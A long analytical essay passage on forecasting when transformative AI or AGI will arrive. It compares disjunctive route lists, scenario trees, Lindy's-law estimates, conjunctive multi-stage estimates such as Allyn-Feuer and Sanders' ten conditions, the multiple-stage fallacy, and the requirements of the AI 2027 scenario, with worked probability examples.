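The modellers handled dependence by using the same uncertain quantities in several pathways. They calculated the computation available in each year once, by dividing a large project's budget by the price of computation, and compared the result with the requirements of the various pathways. If chips stop improving, sufficient hardware arrives later for all of them. Evolution and deep learning would also both be harder if what the modellers call the hard paths hypothesis is true, that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. If small improvements in intelligence are easy to make around the human level,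 most of the pathways become easier.

Neuromorphic AI and emulation are more closely linked. The modellers assume that if neuromorphic AI is a stage on the way to emulation, scientists will have the neuroscience for neuromorphic AI first. Emulation could then arrive first, and so bring the earliest date forward, only if neuromorphic AI is delayed by a lack of hardware that emulation doesn't need.

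Some proposals did not fit the list. One reader suggested recording brain activity and training a neural network to predict it, hoping the network would pick up some of the brain's algorithms. It was unclear whether this counted as deep learning, neuromorphic AI or something else. The reply was that it fell under "other methods", though the model was not great at handling approaches that lie between two categories.

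The modellers also pointed out that taking the earliest of several estimated dates introduces a bias. Suppose that all seven pathways would really succeed in 2060, and that a forecaster's estimate for each could be wrong by up to 15 years either way, with every error in that range equally likely. If the errors are independent, the earliest of the seven estimates will on average be about 2049, because it is likely to be one that erred on the early side. The bias runs the other way when a pathway has several requirements. If it needs both hardware and software, the later of two such estimates will on average be 2065.

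The modellers left both biases uncorrected because they did not know which was larger. In this example, with seven pathways and two requirements each, the biases do not cancel, and the estimated date is between five and six years too early on average. The bias would be smaller if the pathways shared errors, for instance in the price of chips, or if one pathway were clearly ahead of the rest. Still, when adding uncertain routes to a list makes the earliest estimated date earlier, some of that change is likely to come from error.

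For "other methods" the modellers used a deliberately naive calculation. The field had produced about six plausible methods in the 65 years since 1956, which implies about a 9% chance of a new one each year and a 62% chance of at least one within ten years. But they also suggested that a new method might need about 20 years to scale up. With that delay, even an idea from the day after they published could not produce high-level machine intelligence before about 2041. Over the next ten years, the time an idea takes to become useful therefore matters much more than how often new ideas appear.

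The modellers also planned to take a weighted average of the earliest pathway date and forecasts made in other ways, such as extending trends in automation or looking at how long comparably ambitious scientific projects had taken. In a rough example that they called dubious, the history of such projects gave about a 0.9% chance for 2022. Adding a pathway doesn't change that figure, so if the pathways get half the weight, a new one that raises their combined probability by ten points raises the final forecast by five. The post describes the structure of this calculation but leaves most of the numbers to a later phase of the project, so it is not itself a forecast of an early date.

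### Seven scenarios for 2035

The fourth list is explicitly about the near future. In Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025), Zershaaneh Qureshi argued that transformative AI (TAI) could plausibly arrive by 2035. She concentrated on two mechanisms, scaling and recursive improvement, and combined them into five scenarios. Two more scenarios depend on a new approach to AI.

Her five main scenarios come from a decision tree. In Straight Path, scaling meets no serious bottleneck in the next ten years and produces TAI without much help. Quick fixes such as synthetic training data deal with any problems. Dual Engine is the same, except that AI systems also start doing AI research and speed it up.

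In the other three, scaling runs into a serious bottleneck, for example because developers cannot afford enough computation. In Rising Tide, investment from the wider economy overcomes the bottleneck. AI products attract investment, which buys more computation, which leads to better products. In New Spark, this investment is not enough, but automated AI research keeps progress going at its current rate, and TAI is already close. In New Engine, automated research accelerates progress, so TAI can arrive by 2035 even if it is still far off.

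Qureshi also describes sceptics' objections to each mechanism. Scaling might run short of data, power or investment, or the methods might lack the generality that TAI needs. Automated research might hit diminishing returns as the easy improvements run out. She replies that sceptics often show only that growth would not be exponential, and that much slower progress could still reach TAI by 2035. She thinks they would do better to argue that automated research will not begin soon, or that TAI is extremely far away.

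The two mechanisms are less separate than they look in the tree. AI systems must be able to do most of a researcher's job before they can replace researchers, and scaling is the obvious way to make them that capable. New Spark and New Engine therefore require scaling to stall late enough for AI systems to get there. Qureshi also says that automated research would level off without money and motivation from the wider economy, so in both scenarios the economic feedback must be strong enough to sustain the research but too weak to revive scaling by itself.

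She did not consider any one scenario especially likely, but she argued that the existence of so many plausible ones "strengthens the evidence base for short timelines". To see whether it does, suppose a forecaster fills in the tree with these invented numbers.

| Branch | Chance that the world is on this branch | Chance of TAI by 2035 on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | 20% | 50% | 10% |
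| Dual Engine | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Rising Tide | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| New Spark | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| New Engine | 8% | 75% | 6% |
| Scaling stalls and nothing revives progress | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% |

The branches are mutually exclusive, so the forecaster adds their contributions and gets 41%. If someone then divides Dual Engine in two, according to whether the quick fixes involve data or algorithms, its 16% splits into perhaps 9% and 7%, and the total is still 41%. Further division could produce a hundred plausible scenarios that all end in TAI by 2035, without making that outcome any more likely.

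The number of scenarios is therefore not evidence. A list can still correct an oversight. Someone who had considered only Straight Path might have estimated 10%, and should raise that to 41% after accepting the other rows.

A better version of Qureshi's argument rests on her two mechanisms. If the forecaster learned for certain that scaling would hit a serious bottleneck, the first two rows would disappear and the chance of TAI by 2035 would fall only to 25%, because the remaining rows contribute 15% out of a possible 60%. A sceptic who wants to rule out short timelines must therefore do more than show that scaling will stall. How much more depends on the last few probabilities in the table, and the length of the list doesn't help the forecaster choose them.

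One could as easily list scenarios in which TAI does not arrive by 2035. Scaling might continue smoothly but fall short because TAI needs more computation than anyone can buy by then. Scaling might also stall with nothing to replace it. Automated research might start only in the late 2030s, or start early and soon run out of easy improvements, or only sustain the present pace of progress when TAI is still decades away. All five scenarios are built from objections that Qureshi herself discusses, and if having several scenarios were evidence, these would cancel hers.

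Her two remaining scenarios are more likely to add to the total probability, because they depend little on scaling or automated research. In both, developers adopt a new approach to AI that leads to TAI fairly quickly. In the example, the tree gives a 59% chance of no TAI by 2035. If a new approach produced TAI by then in a tenth of those futures, the total probability of TAI would rise from 41% to about 47%.

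## The two-route version: scaling current methods or a new paradigm

In the last example, a new approach to AI had a one in ten chance of producing transformative AI by 2035 if everything else failed. Much of the debate about short timelines is over whether that chance is too low. The most common version of the disjunctive argument has only two routes instead of a long list. Either language models scale to AGI, with whatever additions developers make along the way, or they stall and researchers find something better.

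People usually put this argument to someone who doubts language models, so it has to work even if they stall. In that case it needs three premises:

1. Researchers have a good chance of finding a new paradigm within a few years.
2. The new paradigm has a good chance of being enough for AGI.
3. Developers have a good chance of turning it into AGI in the time that remains.

Multiplying these three chances gives p2 in the fallback formula, the chance that the second route succeeds if scaling fails. If each is 60%, p2 is about 22%.

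### Cheap computation

An argument that holds even if language models fail needs a reason other than their success to expect a breakthrough this decade in particular. The most concrete reason offered is the falling price of computation.

The two-route argument came up in the 2025 discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute. According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes has spent five years studying how the brain works and expects AGI to use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will go. One reader thought the success of language models was the only reason to expect very short timelines, so he or she found Byrnes's doubts about them reassuring. If language models stalled after doing some intelligent things,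 the reader argued, that would not show that researchers were one insight away from AGI.

Another participant answered that researchers can now easily afford training runs that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. On this estimate, a lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a third of Cotra's starting figure. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. If a brain can learn to think with this much computation, some algorithm can too, and researchers can now afford to try many candidates, since $200 million would pay for a thousand runs at the 2025 price.

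The argument must rest on the number of runs, because GPT-3's training run was already about this size in 2020 and did not produce AGI. A start-up or a well-funded university group can now afford such a run, and the largest laboratories can afford thousands.

The first reader asked why one lifetime was the right comparison. A newborn already has a learning algorithm that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, and AI researchers would have to find one too. The reply was that evolution is an extremely wasteful way to search, though the longer comparison deserves some weight. Someone else added that people acquire most of their abilities after birth. The first reader still thought the right figure might be closer to evolution's on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts as one step.

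This disagreement could move the date by decades. Cotra's figure for evolution was about 10^41 operations. The halfway point between that and one lifetime, counted in factors of ten, is about 10^32. A billion dollars bought about 1.5 × 10^27 operations at the 2025 price. If the price kept falling as fast as the argument assumes, and nothing else changed, a billion dollars would buy 10^32 operations after about 30 years.

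Estimates of the brain's computation also vary widely. A commonly quoted figure is 10^18 operations per second, about what each of the world's fastest supercomputers can do. Thirty years at that rate is about 10^27 operations, which would have cost over $600 million in 2025. Few people could afford to test unproven ideas at that price. Byrnes, at the other extreme, thinks AGI could train with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. If he is right, computation has not been the obstacle for some time, and its falling price is no reason to expect AGI now.

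Byrnes relies more on the idea that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple. It has to fit in the human genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm if it is so simple and valuable. Byrnes replies that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, may have a short and elegant proof, yet nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize. That is a fair answer to the critics, but it weakens the case for a short timeline, because a simple algorithm could still take another fifty years to find.

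The participant who pointed to cheap computation gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress with language models fizzled out, depending on how it fizzled. The first reader was mainly worried that people who expected AGI in about ten years because of language models would keep expecting it out of habit after those models failed. By the end, neither was sure that they disagreed.

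Another estimate from the same debate, a 65% chance that language models will have been the key to AGI if it arrives before 2035, is consistent with 20%. If the total chance of AGI by then is 40%, language models account for 26 percentage points and everything else for 14. Language models fail to deliver AGI in the other 74% of futures, so the chance of AGI in those futures is 14 out of 74, or about 19%.

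### The wait for the next big advance

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander estimates the first of the three chances without a theory of what the new paradigm might be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He applies it to the wait between one big advance in AI and the next.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that wait. Suppose the last advance came *a* years ago. If the next one comes within *t* years, the whole wait is at most a + t years, and at least a/(a + t) of it has already passed. A randomly chosen moment has a chance of 1 − a/(a + t) of falling that late, so:

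P(next advance within t years) = t/(a + t)

The chance is 50% when t equals a, and 25% when t is a third of a. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an advance that large within a little over five years. The table below extends the calculation to the rest of his landmarks.

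| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years | 83% |
| Chat training (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years | 38% |
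| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years | 14% |

The result depends most on the choice of landmark. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs something as new as the multi-layer perceptron was (an early neural network with extra layers between input and output) gets 14%, while Alexander gets 53% or 38%. The formula doesn't help to choose between these landmarks, because the choice depends on what language models lack, which is the original disagreement.

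Alexander concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which he says is about as long as believers in language models expect to wait. He is right that a 25% chance is too large to ignore, but he is comparing an early date in one forecast with a typical date in the other. The typical wait for a new paradigm in his own calculation is nine or sixteen years.

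The history is too short to test the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 1985. The next advance on Alexander's list came in 2010. But the rule would also have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the delay does not refute it. The following wait, from 2010 to 2017, was only seven years.

For moderate-sized advances, the 53% in the transformer row is close to the 62% from the count of past methods in *Paths to high-level machine intelligence*. Neither figure is precise, but some new approach within ten years seems about as likely as not.

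Researchers find the easy ideas first, which should make the waits longer, but Alexander argues that fields also gain researchers over time and that the two effects usually cancel. He expects AI to move faster than Lindy's law suggests because its workforce has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will soon contribute to research.

The number of people looking for a new paradigm may not have grown nearly as fast as the field. Alexander himself thinks the leading laboratories will avoid new paradigms while scaling works. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has complained that fundamental AI research is hard to fund. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that test AI systems on unfamiliar problems, has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He thinks OpenAI's success led laboratories to stop publishing their best research and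 drew attention away from everything except language models. If Chollet is right, a stall in language models would free many researchers to work on other approaches, but they would be starting late.

### Whether the new paradigm would be enough

The formula estimates when the next big advance will come, but that advance might not lead to AGI. None of the six landmarks on Alexander's list was enough by itself. After n failures, a crude rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2), which is one in eight here. That is probably too pessimistic, because each landmark built on the earlier ones and the next would start from a much higher level. Still, anyone who uses the dates of past advances to predict the next one should also consider how often those advances fell short of AGI.

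In their written debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen understood Abram Demski to give about a 50% chance to general intelligence that improves itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. Benson-Tilsen objected to inferring from AI's success at many new tasks that current research programmes will soon produce designs that can do truly original work. People may make this inference even while admitting that current systems do much worse at such work. Success at many new tasks is some evidence that researchers are good at extending what AI can do, but it is weaker evidence about original work, where AI has improved much less.

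Several alternative network designs, including Mamba and RWKV, have matched the transformer without doing much better. This may mean that network design matters little and most gains come from scale, or that all these networks share a limitation that only a larger change would remove. Either way, if language models stall, replacing the transformer may not be enough to restart progress.

Alexander also argues that new paradigms have, in the past, allowed scaling to continue after an old method stopped turning computation into results efficiently. He therefore expects the next paradigm to start wherever language models stop and to progress at about the same rate. If he is right, it matters less whether current methods are sufficient, because forecasters can extrapolate the present trend without knowing which method will continue it.

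This assumes that the new method would be competitive from the start. The transformer was competitive early because it could learn from the same text as earlier networks and ran well on existing chips. An algorithm that learned like a brain, without imitating human writing, would have to learn for itself much of what language models have already learned from text. Some of Byrnes's critics think developers would get around this by combining an early version with a language model, which would keep progress fairly smooth. Byrnes thinks imitation would hold such an algorithm back.

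### How fast an idea can become AGI

The new paradigm also has to mature in time. Alexander accepts that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

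Besides scaling up, though, developers also added reinforcement learning from human feedback in those five years. A new paradigm might need similar additions, which more computation could not provide. It might also run badly on chips designed for today's networks.

Byrnes expects a much faster transition. He guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that existing AI cannot, reaching superintelligence will take zero to thirty person-years of further research. He thinks finding the core algorithm is most of the difficulty, and that researchers could then take the remaining details from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. A critic pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting them to their present level took many years.

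The history of the board game Go gives each of them some support. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best in about a day of training. Researchers had taken many years to get Go programs through the human range. A finished algorithm can therefore improve very quickly even when the weaker algorithms before it took a long time to improve.

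In October 2025 Byrnes argued with a sceptic about how long it would take to get all the way from an obscure paper to AGI. The sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. They did not think language models would lead to AGI, and thought it extremely unlikely that any new paradigm would go from conception to AGI in that time.

Byrnes asked what the sceptic would have thought of a similar prediction in 2018. Suppose someone had said that within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an approach that then existed in one or two papers and that hardly anyone took seriously, and researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. AI systems, which could not yet pass a school science test, would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone would have called this absurd, but it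 happened. Byrnes thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who ruled out seven years, and he suggested starting from about even odds.

The sceptic replied that language models had still not reached AGI after those seven years. Even people who expected them to get there mostly thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Counting from other starting points gives much longer times. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, dates from about 1970, and it took some four decades to produce the image-recognition results that convinced the field. Yann LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and estimated in a 2024 interview that it would take at least another decade, and probably much more, though he has given shorter estimates elsewhere. Sutton also published a plan in 2022 and gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence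 by 2030, which might not mean having built it.

Both sides chose examples that suited them. Byrnes picked the fastest known case, and the sceptic picked ideas that took decades to become practical because computers were too slow. The conditions that delayed backpropagation are partly gone, since researchers now have far more computation and much better software for running large experiments. The sceptic doubted that tools built for deep learning would help with a very different approach. General tools for spreading a program across thousands of machines should be useful for almost anything, but chips and code tuned for transformers may not be.

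The comparison with 2018 is a good reason to reject 0.1%, but it does not establish even odds, because the technology in the example has not clearly reached AGI. Byrnes did not need even odds. He said that, if language models do not scale to AGI, he would hardly have objected to a figure of "less than 20%", and that his own median date for AGI was somewhat later than 2032.

Development time can be added to Alexander's formula by shortening the period in which the advance has to come. For AGI to arrive within ten years when development takes five, the advance must come within the first five.

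| Development time | Advance in time, if the last was 9 years ago | Advance in time, if the last was 16 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| 3 years | 44% | 30% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 7 years | 25% | 16% |

These figures still assume that the advance is enough for AGI. If it has an even chance of being enough, the figures in the five-year row become 18% and 12%. The even chance is invented, but the results are close to the 20% estimate based on cheap computation. They would be higher if someone has already published the crucial idea, because only the development time would be left. Byrnes thinks this is quite possible, since many approaches have been in development for years without doing anything that would attract attention.

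### An early peak and a long tail

So far the calculations have treated ten years as one block. The chance of AGI through scaling may be concentrated in the first few of those years, because computation cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Developers can take a larger share of the chips that existing factories make, but eventually the industry has to build new factories, which is slow. The dates are uncertain, but some participants in these debates expect this to slow growth between 2030 and 2032, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that language models will run out of new human text around 2028. Epoch AI also expects rising costs to slow the growth of computation.

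Suppose each tenfold increase in computation has a 15% chance of being enough for AGI if earlier increases were not, and that computation grows tenfold every two years from 2027 through 2030 and tenfold every ten years after that. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is then about 8% in 2027 but only about 1% in 2031. The cumulative chance reaches 28% by the end of 2030 and 50% only in 2053. Each year from 2027 through 2030 is therefore more likely than any later year, although AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

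Adding a new paradigm with a constant 2% chance of success each year, independent of scaling, raises the total probability by the end of 2030 only from 28% to 33%, but it moves the median from 2053 to 2038. A modest second route makes little difference while scaling is fast. It matters much more after scaling slows, because computation that has become cheap stays cheap for experiments even when the largest training runs stop growing. If a serious search began only after scaling stalled, the forecast could have a second, later peak, as the researcher John Wentworth's does.

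A forecast of this kind should fall if 2030 passes without AGI. In the example, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 46% at the start of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance for the following ten years is 31%, and more than half of the remaining yearly chance comes from the new paradigm. In practice the forecast should fall further, since four years of fast scaling without AGI would also suggest that a 15% chance for each tenfold increase was too high.

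### Broad timelines

Many published forecasts have an early peak and a long tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a very wide forecast like this, in which transformative AI could plausibly come next year or several decades from now. His own median is 2038, and his central 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

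Ord reaches this from the disagreement among well-informed people, not by adding up routes. He points out that anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These are different events, but the difference seems too small to explain a gap of nearly twenty years.

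Many of these forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for short timelines, gives only a 27% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by 2028, the year his forecast peaks. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

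Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach. The width of the averaged forecast reflects doubt about who is right, and it would be just as wide if all three agreed that only one route to AGI existed. Disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to make a broad forecast, but it isn't evidence that there are several routes. It is also a limited guide to how broad the forecast should be, because experts read one another and respond to the same news. For example, the average forecast of the time until AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

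Ord's forecast is compatible with much of what both sides say. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is high enough to justify urgent preparation, but he thinks it will probably take more than ten. If it does, he expects the technology to look different. Transformers did not exist nine years ago, and he thinks another nine years could well change the core methods of AI again. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s or later, a forecaster who has ruled out new paradigms may be wrong about the kind of system, even if they are right about the date.

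## The opposing argument from many required steps

Listing everything that a route to transformative AI requires can make the same event look unlikely. If scaling needs six things by 2035, including enough electricity and no law that stops it, a forecaster who gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them gets 26% for the route. Another forecaster might see ways around the same conditions. Artificial data might replace human text, and a laboratory that cannot get a grid connection might build its own power station. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a route can have several requirements and there can be more than one way to meet each of them.

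For conditions that must all hold, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditions can depend on one another, but the forecaster has to estimate each later probability for a world where the earlier conditions already hold. That world may be very different from the present one.

### Ten conditions for 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used this rule in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. Many valuable tasks are physical, so matching people at cognitive work would not be enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap one with uneven abilities would qualify. They split the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into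 ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition, by 2043 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
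| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high estimates. Ten equal estimates would each have to be 79% to reach 10%, whereas theirs have a geometric mean of 58%. That is a big difference, but someone could reach 10% without being nearly certain of any step.

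Much of the pessimism comes from the contest's definition. By Karnofsky's standard, AI that did all the work of human scientists could count as transformative even if it cost more than $25 an hour to run, had no robots, and ran on far fewer chips than it would take to replace most workers. Deleting the table's rows for those three conditions leaves about 9%, more than twenty times the published figure. The comparison is only rough, because the later estimates in the table were made on the assumption that the deleted conditions hold. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano called one such demanding definition of AGI "relatively extreme" and said he usually thought about transformative AI instead. He also expected that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. If he is right, AI that falls well short of the contest's definition could help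 meet the remaining conditions.

The technical estimates date from 2023, and some now look too low. Developers had not yet used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That makes a 60% chance of finding the algorithms within twenty years look low. Doubts about whether AI can learn quickly enough are also much weaker in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model within months and then run many copies. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which should raise the estimate for chips and power. Cheap robots that can do most physical work still do not exist.

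Someone who now treated the algorithms, the learning and the chips as certain would get a total of 3.6%. It is still so low mainly because of the 16% for running costs. That estimate depends on a guess at how much computation an AGI would use, which nobody could measure in 2023. Raising the 16% to 50% would bring the total to 11%.

Readers of the original post suspected that the list counted some failures twice. One asked what the 60% for algorithms covered, since the case for that figure drew on all the ways complicated projects go wrong, and later rows seemed to lower the odds again for similar problems. Another noted that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first five conditions only about a 1% chance of holding by 2043. If they do hold by then, AI will probably have met the last of them just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere.

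Sanders thanked this second critic for examining specific stages. The objection is sound if the first five estimates already account for wars, pandemics and the other disruptions. If they assume no such disruptions, the last five rows have to cover the whole twenty years. Transformative AI by 2043 remains unlikely on these estimates either way, since deleting all five of those rows raises the total only to 1.1%.

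### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes the standard reply to arguments like this. He thinks the method itself produces numbers that are too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his view with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

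A low initial estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only even odds at the fifth. As an invented example, suppose there was a one in three chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise he was a weak one, with a 30% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is about 18%, not 2%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably strong. After four wins, his chance of passing the last two is 79%. Even odds at the first stage can therefore be consistent with a later estimate close to the markets' figure.

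The same thing could happen with AI. A world that can run AGI for $25 an hour has a great deal of cheap engineering talent, which could work on robots and chip factories. One reader objected to multiplying the probabilities for cheap AGI and for chip production because they were correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the factors were "massively correlated", but said they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips assumed that the earlier conditions held, and would have been much lower without that assumption, so they had applied the rule correctly. But 46% may still be too low for such a strange world. Arbital warns that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

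Leaving out alternatives has a similar effect. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid one. In the table above, running costs and chip production might partly substitute for each other. If AGI needed very little computation, the world could run many copies without a massive increase in chip production.

Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people prefer middling probabilities. Ten stages that together have a 50% chance must average about 93% each, but a run of estimates that high looks reckless, and readers who have learned to distrust overconfident experts may find it especially hard to give them. Anyone who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding stages. He concluded that multiplying the probabilities of stages is "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use it.

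That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is correct. If an event really needs ten things, the chance of all ten happening is the right number to estimate. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in the inputs, and a critic should be able to point to the stage that is optional or has too low a probability. The two readers who questioned the 60% and the derailment rows did this. Calling any long product a fallacy would also give forecasters an excuse not to check whether a favourite scenario depends on many things going right.

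### A scenario that does need every step

Some scenarios do depend on many things going right. In AI 2027, published in 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others describe AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent before the end of 2027. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Steve Newman identified four requirements for events to move that fast.

The scenario requires AI to speed up its own development until, by the end, research is moving 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. Newman gave one possible set of gains that would produce this speedup. AI systems might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half the experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. Multiplied together, these gains give 2,500. He thought any one of them would be a remarkable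 achievement.

AI also has to become good at a wide range of work. Current systems do very well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder to a person. Lifland expects that learning to handle large software projects will teach them the judgement they need elsewhere, such as noticing when an approach is failing. If that judgement does not carry over, automating all the work involved in AI research will be harder, and developers will need more time to train AI systems for everything else.

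The third requirement is that nearly all of this can happen inside the laboratory, because the scenario's pace leaves little time to release a product and learn from mistakes. Newman contrasts this with Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which has spent many years testing cars on real roads. When Waymo rented a parking lot beside two San Francisco apartment buildings, its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which its developers had clearly not foreseen in any simulation.

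Finally, people have to start the process without much help from AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected that an AI able to do any coding task as well as the best engineer would make research five times as fast. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go exactly five times as fast. But research also has to wait for computers to run experiments, so Newman concluded that AI would have to do much more than 80% of the work, or help in some other way, such as choosing better experiments.

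Newman added that there must be no unexpected hurdles, such as a major geopolitical disruption or a missing ability that takes a difficult breakthrough. He gave no probabilities. Because the scenario needs all five requirements, the right method is to multiply their probabilities. If each had a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones were met, the scenario would have about an 8% chance of happening on schedule.

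A failed requirement might only delay superintelligence, though. If AI made research 50 times as fast instead of 2,500 times, the scenario would not finish in 2027, but transformative AI could still arrive within ten years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not treat 2027 as certain. Their model gave a significant chance that superintelligence would not arrive before 2100, and by the time they published, their best guess was already somewhat later than the scenario's date. The model also allowed for unexpected delays, though Newman was unsure whether it allowed enough. An 8% chance that AI 2027 happens on schedule is therefore compatible with a much higher chance of transformative AI by 2035.

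### Obstacles that nobody has named

A list of hurdles leaves out the ones nobody has foreseen. This problem came up in the 2025 debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live session, compared their exchange to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen could name something language models lacked and Demski could suggest a way to fix it. Bagiński said that after several rounds, Demski ought to expect further shortcomings that neither of them had thought of. To be confident of superintelligence soon, Bagiński argued, Demski would need an understanding of intelligence that dealt with all of them in advance.

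Bagiński took the comparison from debates about AI safety, and Demski thought it failed when applied to AI progress. The first missed problem in safety could kill everyone, but capability researchers who miss one can try again, so for them it is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". Demski also thought that AI systems might soon be good enough to help with the research, even if they still had basic limitations compared with people.

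In the comments, Bagiński replied that unlimited retries show only that researchers would eventually succeed, whereas the dispute was about a 60% chance by 2030. The failures might also share a hidden cause that would remain no matter how many of them researchers fixed one at a time. Demski answered that better AI would make each round of fixes faster. Researchers could also find the cause by looking for a pattern in the small failures.

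Retries help less when each attempt takes longer. If every attempt to overcome an obstacle has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. A laboratory that needs two months per attempt can make all five within a year. If each attempt takes five years, as developing a new kind of AI system might, there is time for only two in a decade, and the chance falls to 36%.

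Additional attempts also help less if they all lack the same idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody is close to the necessary idea, in which case every attempt will fail, and otherwise each attempt has a 40% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is only 46%. After five failures, the sixth has about a 3% chance, because the failures suggest that the idea is missing.

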